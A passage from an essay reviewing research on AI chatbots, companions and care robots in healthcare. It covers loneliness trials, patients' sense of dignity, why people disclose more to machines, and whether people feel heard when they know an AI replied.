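Longer experiments are less encouraging. Researchers at the University of British Columbia followed 296 students in their first term. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote one sentence in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who texted another student became less lonely, and that the chatbot worked no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction in their loneliness at around 9%.

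This is some of the best evidence that a person adds something a supportive machine lacks. That may be recognition, since a fellow student who texts back has chosen to reply. Or it may be that two new students can complain about the same lecturer and meet for coffee, which a student and a chatbot can't do. Testing these explanations separately would have required a group who texted a chatbot while believing it was a student.

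Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked people to either use a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. They found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or in people's relationships. After one and two weeks, the chatbot users reported a stronger wish to connect with others. That could mean the chatbot had made company more appealing, or that it had not met their need for company.

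A much larger experiment is more worrying. The economic research network CESifo followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that talking to a chatbot could make people feel better about the conversation and still leave them lonelier. If so, a patient's satisfaction at the end of a call is a poor guide to how the calls affect her over a month.

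### Do heavy users become lonely, or lonely people heavy users?

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Because the study had no group that went without a chatbot, the time of year could explain both changes.

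The study's better-known finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants decided for themselves how long to talk beyond the minimum, so people who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to talk more. The finding therefore doesn't show that longer use caused the worse outcomes.

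Adjusting for initial loneliness helps, but it doesn't account for later events. If a man's closest friend moves away in the second week, he may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, even though the chatbot did him no harm. De Freitas and colleagues found the opposite correlation, with people who sent their companion more messages getting slightly more relief. This is no better as evidence of benefit, because people may write more when a conversation is going well.

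None of this shows that heavy use is safe. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people. Chatbots may be crowding out friends, or people may be turning to chatbots as their friendships fade. Assigning some people to 5 minutes a day and others to 30 would be a better test. Fang and colleagues did not assign usage time, so their evidence is stronger on what they did assign, such as the type of conversation. Personal conversations left people lonelier than open-ended ones, but only by about 0.03 on a four-point scale, which is too little for anyone to notice.

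### Outcomes that few trials measure

Most of these studies end within about two months, and a person's relationships may take longer to change. The review that Yesil summarises found little follow-up beyond three months, and *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites an earlier review that found no substantial effects on depression or anxiety at three months. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether companions make people more or less willing to have similar conversations with other humans. So almost no research has tested Inzlicht and colleagues' worry that people will get used to unlimited sympathy and find their relatives cold.

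Trials of this size are also likely to miss rare, serious harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 500, a trial with 100 users would have about an 82% chance of including no such case, and the average symptom score might look excellent.

Researchers seldom check whether people who use a chatbot go on to seek human help, which the chatbot could make more or less likely. A man who feels a little better after talking to one every night may put off seeing a doctor about his depression for another year. But *The Digital Mirror* describes a trial by Sharp among people waiting for eating-disorder treatment, in which those who used a chatbot were more likely to take up the treatment.

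## What makes patients feel treated as persons?

For more than twenty years, researchers have asked patients directly whether they felt that anyone took them seriously, something symptom scales do not record. The two sides of the dispute should expect different answers.

If recognition matters to patients, they should mention it separately from their doctors' skill and the results of treatment. A man whose hip operation went perfectly might still complain that the surgeon discussed him with students as though he were not in the room. If only results matter to patients, then among those who received equally skilful treatment and recovered equally well, the ones who were treated with respect should rate their care only slightly higher, if at all.

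These predictions concern what patients value, so they cannot settle the whole dispute. Sparrow thinks recognition benefits even people who never notice it. A hedonist can agree that a rude surgeon spoils a hospital stay, because rudeness is unpleasant. Patients can also report only how someone *seemed* to regard them. Patients' answers matter most on a desire theory, because they are evidence of what patients want.

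### What dying patients say about dignity

In some of the best-known research, *Dignity in the Terminally Ill*, Kristjanson, Chochinov and colleagues (2002) interviewed 50 patients with advanced cancer about what dignity meant to them. They sorted the answers into three groups, which make up the "dignity model". The first group covers concerns that come from the illness. The second covers attitudes and habits that help patients keep their sense of dignity. CareSearch's *Dignity Conserving Care* defines the third, the "social dignity inventory", as the quality of interactions with other people that strengthen or weaken a patient's sense of dignity.

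The same group later turned the model into a list of 22 possible concerns. In *Dignity in the Terminally Ill: Revisited*, Chochinov, Kristjanson and colleagues (2006) asked 211 palliative care patients whether each concern affected or could affect their sense of dignity. For "not being treated with respect or understanding", 87.1% agreed, a higher share than for almost any other concern.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because more than half of the patients also agreed with 20 of the other concerns. People reading such a list may find it easier to say yes than no. Of all the concerns, only the feeling that life no longer had meaning or purpose predicted how much dignity patients felt they had overall. Few of these patients had experienced a lack of respect, which may be why it didn't explain differences in their sense of dignity, even if being respected mattered to all of them.

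Feeling like a burden tied for first, also at 87.1%. A machine might help with this, because a patient who hates asking a tired nurse for a third glass of water may not mind asking a robot.

Chochinov's group also designed the Patient Dignity Question, which staff use to ask what they need to know about someone "as a person" to give the best possible care. In *Eliciting Personhood Within Clinical Practice*, Chochinov, McClement and colleagues (2014) put it to 66 palliative care patients and 60 relatives. The researchers summarised each answer, read the summary back to check it, and asked if they could add it to the patient's notes. Nearly everyone (97%) agreed, and 93% thought the information was important for staff to know.

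The 137 staff who read the summaries filled in 293 evaluations. They reported learning something new in 90% of these, being affected emotionally in 64%, and that the summary had influenced their empathy in 59%. In only 44% did they report that it had influenced the care they gave. The patients may have wanted the staff to know who they were, whether or not this changed their treatment. A hedonist might see no value in a summary that didn't influence care, unless the patient enjoyed being asked.

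A chatbot could ask the question and write the summary, perhaps more patiently than a busy nurse, but it could not be moved by the answers as a human reader would be. An AI system could therefore keep much of what people seemed to like about the exercise if it passed the answers to the nurses, but not if it only used them to personalise its own replies.

Not every patient welcomes the question. When staff on a palliative care unit asked something similar on admission, some patients told their life stories but others were irritated, according to *Retrospective qualitative pilot study incorporating patients' personal life aspects on admission*. Some people would rather a nurse knew about their symptoms than their personal lives, and accepting this is also a way of respecting them.

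### Does respect matter when other things are equal?

Beach, Sugarman and colleagues (2005), in *Do Patients Treated With Dignity Report Higher Satisfaction*, come closer to testing the prediction that respect adds little. They analysed answers to a 2001 telephone survey from 5,514 US adults who had received medical care in the previous two years. Interviewers asked how much "respect and dignity" the doctor had shown at the last visit, and whether the doctor had involved them in decisions as much as they wanted.

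About three-quarters of people gave the top answer to each question, but they were not always the same people. About 12% reported a great deal of dignity without enough involvement in decisions, and another 12% reported the reverse. The researchers could therefore estimate how much difference dignity made among people with the same involvement and similar backgrounds.

| What patients reported | With a great deal of dignity | With less dignity |
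|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied with their care over two years | 70% | 38% |
| No occasion when they ignored medical advice | 77% | 73% |
| Had all the preventive tests recommended for them | 68% | 63% |

The gap in satisfaction is very large. The other two gaps are small enough to be due to chance, although both were larger and statistically significant among ethnic minority patients as a group. In that group, 81% of those who reported being treated with a great deal of dignity had always followed advice, compared with 74% of the rest.

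So patients who felt respected had a much better opinion of their care but made only slightly better use of it. This counts against the view that patients value respect only because it leads to better treatment. But Beach and colleagues could not control for the most important factor, how well the treatment had worked, because the survey did not record it, and people who recover may remember their doctors more fondly.

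A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that satisfaction depends entirely on results. Of 1,000 patients, 700 do well and 300 do badly, and 80% of the first group are satisfied but only 20% of the second. Suppose also that 90% of those who did well say their doctor showed them a great deal of dignity, compared with 45% of those who did badly. Then:

- 765 patients report a great deal of dignity, and 531 of them (69%) are satisfied.
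- 235 patients report less, and 89 of them (38%) are satisfied.

These figures are almost the same as the survey's, even though nobody in the example cares about respect. The effect of results on people's memories more likely explains part of the gap than all of it. To explain all of it, the effect would have to be very strong, and many people in the survey had probably seen a doctor about something minor. A better study would record how each patient's treatment turned out and compare patients with similar results.

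Beach and colleagues suggest that patients can somehow tell when a doctor values them, but they acknowledge that the survey question did not define dignity. Someone who answered "a great deal" might have been thinking of a doctor who listened, or one who knocked before coming in.

### What patients complain about

Interviews give a better idea of what people have in mind. *A taxonomy of dignity* (Jacobson, 2009) is based on 64 interviews, most of them in Toronto. The interviewees were people on the margins of society, such as homeless people and people with addictions, and people who provided services to them or worked on health and human rights. Jacobson's distinction between "human dignity" and "social dignity" is close to the one between dignity as status and realised dignity.

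Jacobson lists 24 ways to violate social dignity. They include dismissal (ignoring or discounting what someone knows, needs or feels), objectification (treating someone as a thing) and grouping (seeing someone only as a member of a category). A doctor could do all of these while making the right diagnosis. People evidently complain about how others regard them, not only about results.

Some items on the list require a subject. A person might feel contempt or revulsion for a homeless man, but a chatbot that is not a subject cannot. However, a telephone menu can leave out his problem, and a triage program trained on biased records can rate every homeless patient as less urgent. He may feel dismissed in both cases, although no one has dismissed him personally.

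Jacobson's participants talked readily about violations of their dignity, but needed prompting to recall times when someone had strengthened it. People may think about recognition mainly when they lack it. If so, researchers who ask contented patients what they value about their care will tend to underestimate how much recognition matters to them.

Studies of ordinary patients find similar complaints. *Exploring patient perspectives*, based on group discussions in Lebanon, reports that people's good and bad experiences of hospital staff were "not necessarily tied to the bio-physical outcome of treatment". In *Examining the experiences of vulnerably housed patients visiting Kingston, Ontario's emergency departments*, people without secure housing said that staff had treated them as less than human, but one woman praised a team for recognising that she had "a legitimate problem". Her praise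 fits Bornemann-Cimenti's argument that believing patients is part of recognising them.

However, patients do not always separate recognition from the rest of the service. Abaidoo, Essuman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards dignified healthcare*, held 13 focus groups with 90 people who had used hospitals in Ghana. Participants' complaints about disrespect included rude staff and a lack of privacy, but also long waits, confusing buildings and missing medicines. A woman who has lost a day's earnings to reach an empty pharmacy may conclude that nobody in charge values her time, even though a philosopher might call the shortage a failure of supply.

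An AI system could resolve some of these complaints by answering at once and giving clear directions. But participants in Ghana also wanted a warm welcome. One said that when staff receive patients kindly and listen to them, "the pains always reduce". If that is literally true, recognition, or at least the appearance of it, also improves outcomes, and a study that held outcomes fixed would understate its value.

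### The staff are usually to blame

Nearly all the personal slights in these studies came from human staff. *Patients' perception of medical care in the hospital environment* analyses complaints about doctors on a public website. The most common type was neglect of duty, at 39%, and others concerned cruelty or disdain. In *Examining the patient- and system-related forces influencing the responsiveness*, hip fracture patients found staff rude and unresponsive, and a theatre nurse in Zimbabwe said that staff shortages leave people so tired that they become rude without meaning to.

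Critics of machine care therefore cannot assume that a human carer will recognise the patient as a person. But these studies do not show that machines would do better. The patients were describing care from people, so staff were almost the only ones who could have been at fault.

People can also repair the damage in a way that is harder for a machine. For *Dignity encounters*, researchers interviewed couples living with long-term illness, who sometimes told staff directly that they were disappointed. The staff then changed their attitude and became more responsive. A chatbot may change its replies when a patient objects, but Darwall would say the couples got something more, because the staff accepted that the couples had a right to complain.

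### Early studies of medical AI

Before language models became common, research on AI in medicine usually concerned computers that made diagnoses or recommended treatments. In experiments reported in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019), people were less willing to use an automated provider than a human one, and would pay less for it. The researchers attributed this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that AI is less able than a human to take account of what is unusual about a person. People who thought of themselves as more unusual resisted AI more.

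Uniqueness neglect may just be a worry about getting the wrong treatment, although it sounds like a complaint about recognition and resembles what Jacobson calls grouping. A man who reacts badly to common painkillers wants his doctor to know this so that he gets a drug that suits him. In a further experiment, Longoni and colleagues found that the resistance disappeared when they described the AI's care as personalised. That description did not turn the AI into a subject, so these people probably wanted advice that fitted them.

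The resistance also disappeared when the AI only supported a human's decision. This result is harder to interpret, because a doctor can both correct the advice and recognise the patient. In a reply to critics, Longoni and colleagues (2020) explained that people weigh their dislike of AI against other considerations. Someone might prefer a human to an equally good machine but choose the machine if it were clearly better.

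In *Medical AI and human dignity*, Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022) asked people directly about dignity. Participants imagined a medical decision made by either a human or an AI, with either good or bad news. Their sense of respectful and dignified treatment depended more on who made the decision when it was a diagnosis, and more on the result when it was about who would get scarce medical resources.

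The experiment therefore partly supports each side. It also gives some support to the doubt about Beach and colleagues' survey, since people who get bad news, such as losing a place on a transplant list, may feel less respected by whoever made the decision.

Wagner describes another experiment, in which Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues randomly assigned patients to one of three scenarios: ordinary in-person care, AI-assisted care that a physician oversaw, or care from AI alone. Patients in the AI-only group reported less trust, less satisfaction and less willingness to use such care in future than the other two groups. According to Wagner, they missed empathy, accountability and a sense of safety in the relationship.

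### Which complaints would a better machine remove?

More recent interviews show that people have many different worries about medical AI. *Cautious optimism* (Townsend, Hodge and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people in the UK, 17 of whom said they belonged to a minority or marginalised group. The researchers described an example system that takes emergency patients' symptoms and vital signs, then suggests tests and possible diagnoses for a clinician to approve. Four of the 20 did not trust medical AI at all, and 11 trusted it only sometimes or with reservations.

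The most common worries were that some people would not get access to AI (15 participants), that it would be biased (11), and that it would make mistakes (11). None of these is primarily about recognition. But one participant said that talking to AI gave them "a sense of isolation", and another found it hard to believe that a machine could offer empathetic care or would ever understand tragedy or abuse.

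We can separate these worries by asking whether each would remain if the machine worked perfectly, and whether a clinician overseeing it could help.

| Worry | Would a better machine remove it? | Could a clinician behind the machine help? |
|---|---|---|
| It will get my diagnosis wrong | Yes | Yes, by catching the mistake |
| It will leak my records | Yes, if the hospital also protects them | Hardly |
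| Its advice will suit someone else | Yes, if it takes my circumstances into account | Yes, by adjusting the advice |
| It will discount what I say | Partly, since it could record and act on my account | Yes, by reading my account and believing it |
| I will feel alone with it | Perhaps, but not if what I want is a person | Only by talking to me as well |

The fourth worry is the most complicated, because several of Townsend and colleagues' participants had already had this experience with doctors. One thought doctors had not believed them because they were young, and expected a machine to do better. Another said doctors sometimes did not take her seriously because of her gender, and she thought AI could help correct this if its developers kept human prejudice out of it. Others were afraid AI would dismiss them because of their accent or English.

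If a machine accurately recorded a young patient's account of her pain and ordered the right scan, it would give her much of what the doctors had denied her. On Kreitmair's view, the machine would still not believe her, because it doesn't believe anyone. The patient might not mind, particularly if the scan persuaded the doctors. Anyone who says she is still missing something has to explain why she should prefer a person who could have believed her but didn't.

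The last worry is closest to Kreitmair's complaint. It came up in only some of the interviews, but a sample of 20 people, chosen for the widest range of views, cannot show how common it is among patients. One participant said more specifically that they would not want to learn they had cancer from an AI-generated report. Someone could feel this way and still be happy for a machine to book the scan.

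### Imagining an AI nurse and talking to one

Most of these people were predicting how they would feel, and they may be wrong, as people often are about their future feelings. Therabot's users rated their bond with it highly, which patients who had only read about AI care might not have expected. But people who dislike the idea of a therapy chatbot are unlikely to volunteer for a trial of one, so these ratings may be higher than other people would give.

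People who have used a chatbot give more mixed reports than the predictions or Therabot's ratings suggest. Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, asked 100 employees of a US technology company to work through a stressful situation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot had no name or face and gave no advice, but it acknowledged what people wrote and led them through 11 questions. Many said they felt validated, and some liked being able to think without anyone judging them. Others found the chatbot scripted, and opinions differed on its expressions of empathy.

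The employees' stress about the situation fell by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale, though without a comparison group we can't tell how much of this was due to the chatbot. They were also at work rather than ill, and a person who is content to discuss a difficult colleague with a chatbot might feel differently about discussing a tumour.

In *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care*, Wester, Cox and colleagues (2026) had eighteen university chaplains from four Nordic countries build chatbots for imaginary students, including one who was grieving, and then try them out. The chaplains complained that the chatbots answered too fast, wrote too much and asked too many questions, which a developer could fix quickly. They also felt that a chatbot could not help a student carry a burden because it could not take on responsibility, a problem that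 changing its instructions would not fix.

Chaplains know a great deal about listening, but they were judging on behalf of hypothetical students, and they may not be neutral about a machine that does part of their job. Asking real students after several months of use would be more informative, because they may come to resent a chatbot they enjoyed at first, or get used to one they dreaded and stop noticing that no one is there.

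Even a mistaken prediction can affect a patient's care. If the woman with heart failure expects an automated caller to ignore what she says, she may not pick up, and nobody will find out that she is taking her tablet at the wrong time of day.

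## Why do some people tell a machine what they would not tell a person?

One patient may distrust an automated caller and not pick up the phone, but another may tell it something he hides from his nurse. Many people with heart failure take water tablets, which make them need the toilet urgently. Suppose a man has started skipping his whenever he has to catch a bus, because of an accident he has told nobody about. He assures the nurse that he takes them every morning. If he would tell a machine the truth because no person was listening, his doctor could move the dose to later in the day and his care would improve.

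### A program or a puppet

Researchers knew long before today's chatbots that people admit more when nobody watches them answer. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) describes a survey method in which an interviewer asks a question and the respondent writes down the answer and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know somebody will read the answer later. The paper also cites a 1996 review which found that people disclosed more on computers than in traditional assessments, especially about things that were illegal, unethical or stigmatised.

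Their own experiment tested whether merely believing that someone is watching makes people disclose less. In it, 239 adults each talked to an animated woman on a screen, who asked where they came from, how well they slept and what they were most proud of. The character nodded, smiled and expressed sympathy. The researchers told some participants that a computer program controlled her, and told the others that a colleague in another room, who could see and hear them, did. They separately varied who really controlled her, so some people who thought they were talking to a program had a hidden human operator.

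Participants who believed a program was running the character were less afraid of being judged than those who believed a human operator was (average scores of 16.5 and 18.6). The difference is modest. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the first group has about a 61% chance of being less afraid than one from the second. The first group also did slightly less impression management, which means presenting oneself in a flattering light (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a program or a human operator actually ran the character made no detectable difference to either score, although the program made more mistakes.

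These scores come from questionnaires, so they measure how people felt, not what they revealed. Lucas and colleagues also published the research in a psychology journal in 2014, with evidence about behaviour. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reports that people disclosed more openly and showed sadness more intensely when they thought they were alone with the computer.

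The results are less reliable than the random assignment suggests, because the researchers excluded more than a third of the participants. They excluded some because the operator had found out what they believed, and others because they did not believe the explanation they heard. People who suspect that a "program" is really a person may be unusually worried about being watched, so excluding them would make the rest of the "program" group look more relaxed.

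The human in this experiment was also a stranger whom the participants could not see. One participant complained about the people listening in: "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." Most of us would feel the same about an eavesdropper. The experiment doesn't show that we would rather confide in a program than in a doctor who has treated us for ten years.

### Soldiers and their symptoms

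In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) used a similar virtual interviewer with US soldiers returning from deployment. These soldiers fill in an official health form that goes into their military records, and many fear that admitting to symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder will harm their careers. The researchers asked members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan about three symptoms: unwanted memories or nightmares, avoiding reminders, and being constantly on guard.

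Twenty-four soldiers reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, only slightly more on an anonymous version, and more than twice as many to the virtual interviewer. A second study compared the anonymous form with the interviewer in a larger group of current and former service members.

| Average number of symptoms reported, out of 3 | On the anonymous form | To the virtual interviewer |
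|---|---|---|
| First study: 24 soldiers | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Second study: all 126 people | 1.05 | 1.21 |
| Second study: those with milder symptoms | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Second study: those with more severe symptoms | 1.95 | 1.92 |

The overall difference in the second study could be due to chance. The difference among people with milder symptoms is much harder to attribute to chance, and these are the people a standard questionnaire is most likely to miss.

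The soldiers told the virtual interviewer more than they wrote on the anonymous form. Nobody was watching in either case, so the absence of a judge cannot explain the difference. Lucas and colleagues attribute it to rapport, because the interviewer asked follow-up questions and said it was sorry to hear about people's troubles. If they are right, people open up most when nobody can judge them but something still responds as though it cared. As-if recognition would then have a medical use, because it would help people disclose more than they would on a form.

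But the extra symptoms could have other explanations. Everyone in the second study completed the form first, which may have reminded them of symptoms they then mentioned in the interview. The form asked for a yes or no, whereas the interviewer let people talk, and a man who has ticked "no" may remember a bad dream once he starts describing his nights. No psychiatrist examined the participants, so we can't be sure that the extra symptoms were signs of a disorder. The researchers also had no human interviewer to compare with the virtual one.

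### One partner under two descriptions

In 2018 Ho, Hancock and Miner published an experiment that isolated the effect of believing one is talking to a machine. Ho describes it in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. Participants chatted online for 25 minutes, either about something that was troubling them or about their schedule for the day. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a person and others that it was a chatbot. Every partner was actually a person, because chatbots at the time could not reply well enough to someone in distress.

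People who talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic and better understood than those who described their schedules. They disclosed just as much, and benefited about as much, when they believed they were talking to a chatbot as when they believed they were talking to a person. So people can apparently get immediate relief from a conversation without believing that another person has heard them.

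The experiment cannot show that a chatbot's replies are as good as a person's, because it did not use a chatbot. It also had only 98 participants, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*, so it could reliably detect only a fairly large difference between the effects of the two beliefs, roughly 0.6 standard deviations. Ho notes that later research found that in some kinds of conversation a chatbot may be more distracting than a person, and ultimately worse.

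In Ho's study, some participants thought they were talking to a chatbot when a human partner was reading their messages and choosing the replies. A partner who read about someone's divorce and chose a kind reply may well have recognised that person as a subject. If so, these participants received recognition without knowing it. A patient who mistakes an AI caller for a nurse is in the opposite position, since she believes that somebody recognises her when nobody does. Ho's results suggest that *believing* in a human listener adds little in the short term, but they don't show what an actual human listener adds.

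### Newer studies disagree

Newer research gives little support to the idea that people generally tell machines more than they tell people. *Digital Confessions* (2024) reports an experiment in which 286 people disclosed something to either a chatbot or a human. They feared judgement less from the chatbot but trusted the human more, and they rated their disclosures to each as equally intimate. The two effects may have cancelled each other out. Of the feelings measured, only a sense of anonymity directly affected how intimate the disclosures were. Hospitals would find that anonymity hard to offer, because their automated calls have to begin by confirming who has answered.

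People also seem to talk about similar things to a machine and to a person. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) describes three laboratory experiments, with 26, 27 and 61 participants, in which a human, a small humanoid robot and a smart speaker each asked personal questions. Another version of the paper, *Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics*, reports that people raised much the same themes and expressed them in similar ways whichever one asked. But the researchers chose the topics. A student asked about money will probably talk about money to anyone, but might mention a gambling debt to a machine and not to a person.

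Two experiments suggest the opposite. *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that people disclosed more to a chatbot when the researchers introduced it as human. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* quotes an explanation that this happened even when participants knew the chatbot was not human. The result is only suggestive, because there were just 22 participants and the conversations were short.

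*Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) had a much larger sample of 373 adults. Participants imagined a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" They were most willing to disclose private information to a doctor in person (4.78 on average), less to a doctor typing on a screen (4.23), and least to a chatbot (3.85). They also did not feel significantly less inhibited with the chatbot.

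The difference between the chatbot and the typing doctor was small enough to be due to chance. Many participants also seem not to have realised that the doctor was human, since those who read the doctor's messages mostly agreed afterwards that they had chatted with a machine. The clearest result is therefore that people would rather discuss hallucinations face to face, perhaps because someone who hears voices needs help as well as a listener, and a doctor in the room can provide it. The participants were also predicting what they would do, and their predictions may be wrong. The man who skips his water tablets, for example, might predict that he would tell his doctor everything.

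In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of how people with mental health disorders use language models, 11 participants valued being able to express themselves without judgement. They typed thoughts they considered "stupid", asked questions that would have embarrassed them in front of a clinician, and described things that felt too heavy to share with people they loved. The participants had all chosen to use a chatbot, so the study doesn't show how common this experience is.

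Some people confide in a machine to avoid upsetting someone, rather than to avoid being judged. A woman may hide her panic attacks from her sick mother because she is sure her mother would sympathise, and she doesn't want to distress her. She can tell a chatbot about them without that concern.

### Who opens up, and about what

Together, the studies suggest that a machine helps most when shame or fear of the consequences is the main thing keeping someone quiet, as with soldiers who have careers to protect and people with social anxiety. *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure* cites earlier research in which socially anxious people disclosed more online when they had fewer non-verbal cues to deal with. A machine seems to help least when people want the listener to act on what they say.

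People may also become less open with a machine over time. Gratch and colleagues mention a study in which patients who dealt repeatedly with an animated character presented themselves more and more favourably, while those who used a text-based system became more candid. Even a drawn face may gradually make people feel observed. If this finding holds up, removing the faces from medical chatbots, as Kreitmair advises, could also make patients more honest.

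Hospitals face a further difficulty, because the man who skips his tablets benefits from telling a machine only if someone reads what he said and changes his prescription. Yet Gratch and colleagues had told the participants who were most at ease that the system preserved their anonymity. A hospital cannot say this to a patient it has just identified, and if it let him think nobody would read the transcript, it would be misleading him to get his secrets.

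The sealed envelope suggests a possible solution, because people wrote honestly even though they knew someone would open it later. Perhaps the man would also be candid if the machine told him that a nurse would read his answers in the morning. A hospital could test this by randomly varying what the machine tells patients about who will read their answers, then checking those answers against an objective measure, such as how often the patients collect their prescriptions.

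### Ease without acceptance

Kreitmair grants that some people worry less about judgement when they talk to a chatbot. But she says that as-if recognition does not make a clinical encounter good, even if it makes patients more willing to reveal health information. Her reason, which she also gives about counselling, is that acceptance requires the possibility of disapproval. She describes acceptance as seeing someone as valuable despite any shortcomings, and concludes that a chatbot cannot accept anyone because it cannot disapprove of anyone.

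*A Conditional Companion* appears to contradict Kreitmair, because it describes language models as offering "unconditional positive regard". The psychologist Carl Rogers made the term famous, and Kreitmair uses it for a counsellor's acceptance. But the disagreement is partly about what the term means, since the researchers apply it to replies that contain no judgement, while Kreitmair means an attitude behind the replies. She could accept everything their participants said and still deny that a model had regarded them positively.

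People who get caring replies without a caring attitude behind them may be missing something they need. A man who has gambled away the money he saved for his daughter's education might tell a chatbot, get a kind reply and sleep properly for the first time in weeks. But he might still believe that anyone who knew would despise him. If he told his brother, and his brother was appalled but came round on Sunday as usual, he would have good evidence that he was wrong. The chatbot's kindness is much weaker evidence, because the chatbot was always going to be kind, so its reply tells him little about how people would react.

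This is probably the best version of Kreitmair's argument, and it does not depend on Hegel. It also explains why the risk of disapproval matters, since a response reassures us about our standing with other people only if it could have been different.

But the man with the water tablets doesn't need reassurance of this kind. He wants to stop having accidents on the bus, and for him, having nobody there to judge him is an advantage, like the screen around a hospital bed. Other people may only want to say something aloud. In *The Value of Companion Dogs as a Source of Social Support*, 69.6% of dog owners reported that at least once a week they told their dog things they told nobody else, and presumably few of them believed the dog had thought about what they said and forgiven them.

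Kreitmair could reply that nobody offers patients a dog instead of a counsellor. That is a fair point about counselling, because shame is often part of why people seek it, and a client who is only put at ease may leave still ashamed. The point is much weaker against a machine that asks about alcohol, sex or missed tablets and passes the answers to a doctor. Kreitmair shows that being at ease is different from being accepted, but a patient can need to feel at ease without needing acceptance.

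Much then depends on what people do after telling a machine. The gambler may find it easier to tell his brother after saying it once, or he may feel relieved enough to put off telling him for another year. Sharp's finding that chatbot users were more likely to take up eating-disorder treatment gives some support to the first possibility. The disclosure experiments do not show what happens later, because they measured what people said or felt at the time. Researchers could ask participants a few months later whether they had told anyone else and whether they were still as ashamed.

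### Bodily care without a witness

People want privacy for their bodies as well as their secrets. In *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021) expect people to prefer a robot's help with tasks they normally do alone, such as using the toilet, washing and dressing. A human helper witnesses these tasks, but a robot is more like a tool, so using one is closer to managing alone and preserves more of the person's dignity.

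Felber and colleagues rely on Jacobson's distinction between two parts of social dignity. Dignity-of-self is a person's self-respect and confidence, and dignity-in-relation is the respect that other people's behaviour conveys. They think a robot in the bathroom protects dignity-of-self without affecting dignity-in-relation, because people do not look for company there. They would leave meals, hairdressing and medical examinations to humans, because people value the contact.

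They present the preference for robots as a reasonable assumption, not a survey finding. It is plausible for a man who needed no help until his stroke last month, but less so for a woman whom the same carer has washed for five years and who might miss the conversation. A clumsy machine could also be more humiliating than a tactful nurse.

The argument works only if nobody is watching. A robot that washes people will probably need cameras, and its manufacturer may want to review the footage when something goes wrong. Apart from being undressed, a resident who knows this is in much the same position as the participants who thought that a stranger in the next room could see them.

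Some patients also need another person to see their condition. A man with a new colostomy bag may be convinced that his body now disgusts people. If a nurse chats about football while changing the bag, he learns that it doesn't have to. He can't learn this from a robot, because a robot is never disgusted by anything. Kreitmair's point about acceptance therefore applies to bodies too. But the same man may be glad to have a machine change the bag a year later, when he no longer needs convincing.

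Felber and colleagues respond to the objection that robots cannot recognise anyone's worth. They argue that dogs can't either, at least not as a human could, yet people find their relationships with dogs meaningful and dignified. The comparison is shaky, because a dog is at least pleased to see its owner. But they don't need it to defend using robots to help people off the toilet, because few people hope for recognition from whatever is helping them there.

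The people who provide the robot can still recognise the resident. A nurse who helps a patient to the bathroom, then steps out and shuts the door, treats her as someone whose privacy matters. A care home does something similar if it asks residents which kinds of help embarrass them and buys a machine to provide that help. Felber and colleagues hope that carers would then have more time to talk to residents. If the home cuts its staff instead, as Sparrow would expect, residents will have privacy in the bathroom but less company for the rest of the day.

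## Do people feel as well understood when they know a machine is answering?

A man may be glad that nobody is there when a machine helps him off the toilet, but he probably wants somebody to be listening when he talks about his wife's death. Psychologists have tested how much this matters by giving people replies from AI systems and from humans, and varying what they believe about who replied. Several of the experiments ask people how heard they felt, as De Freitas and colleagues did with users of their AI companion.

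### The words and the label

In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) separately measured the effect of a machine's wording, compared with a person's, and the effect of knowing that a machine wrote the reply.

The researchers asked people to record a description of a complicated situation in their lives, such as losing a job or looking after a partner injured in a road accident. Either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat then wrote each person a reply meant to make them feel understood. The researchers kept the replies to similar lengths, and told some recipients truthfully whether a person or Bing Chat had written the reply, but told others the opposite. The recipients then rated how heard they felt on a scale from 1 to 7.

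| | Told that a human wrote it | Told that an AI wrote it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An AI wrote it** | about 6.1 | about 5.4 | 5.74 |
| **A human wrote it** | about 5.5 | about 4.8 | 5.17 |
| **Average** | 5.81 | 5.13 | |

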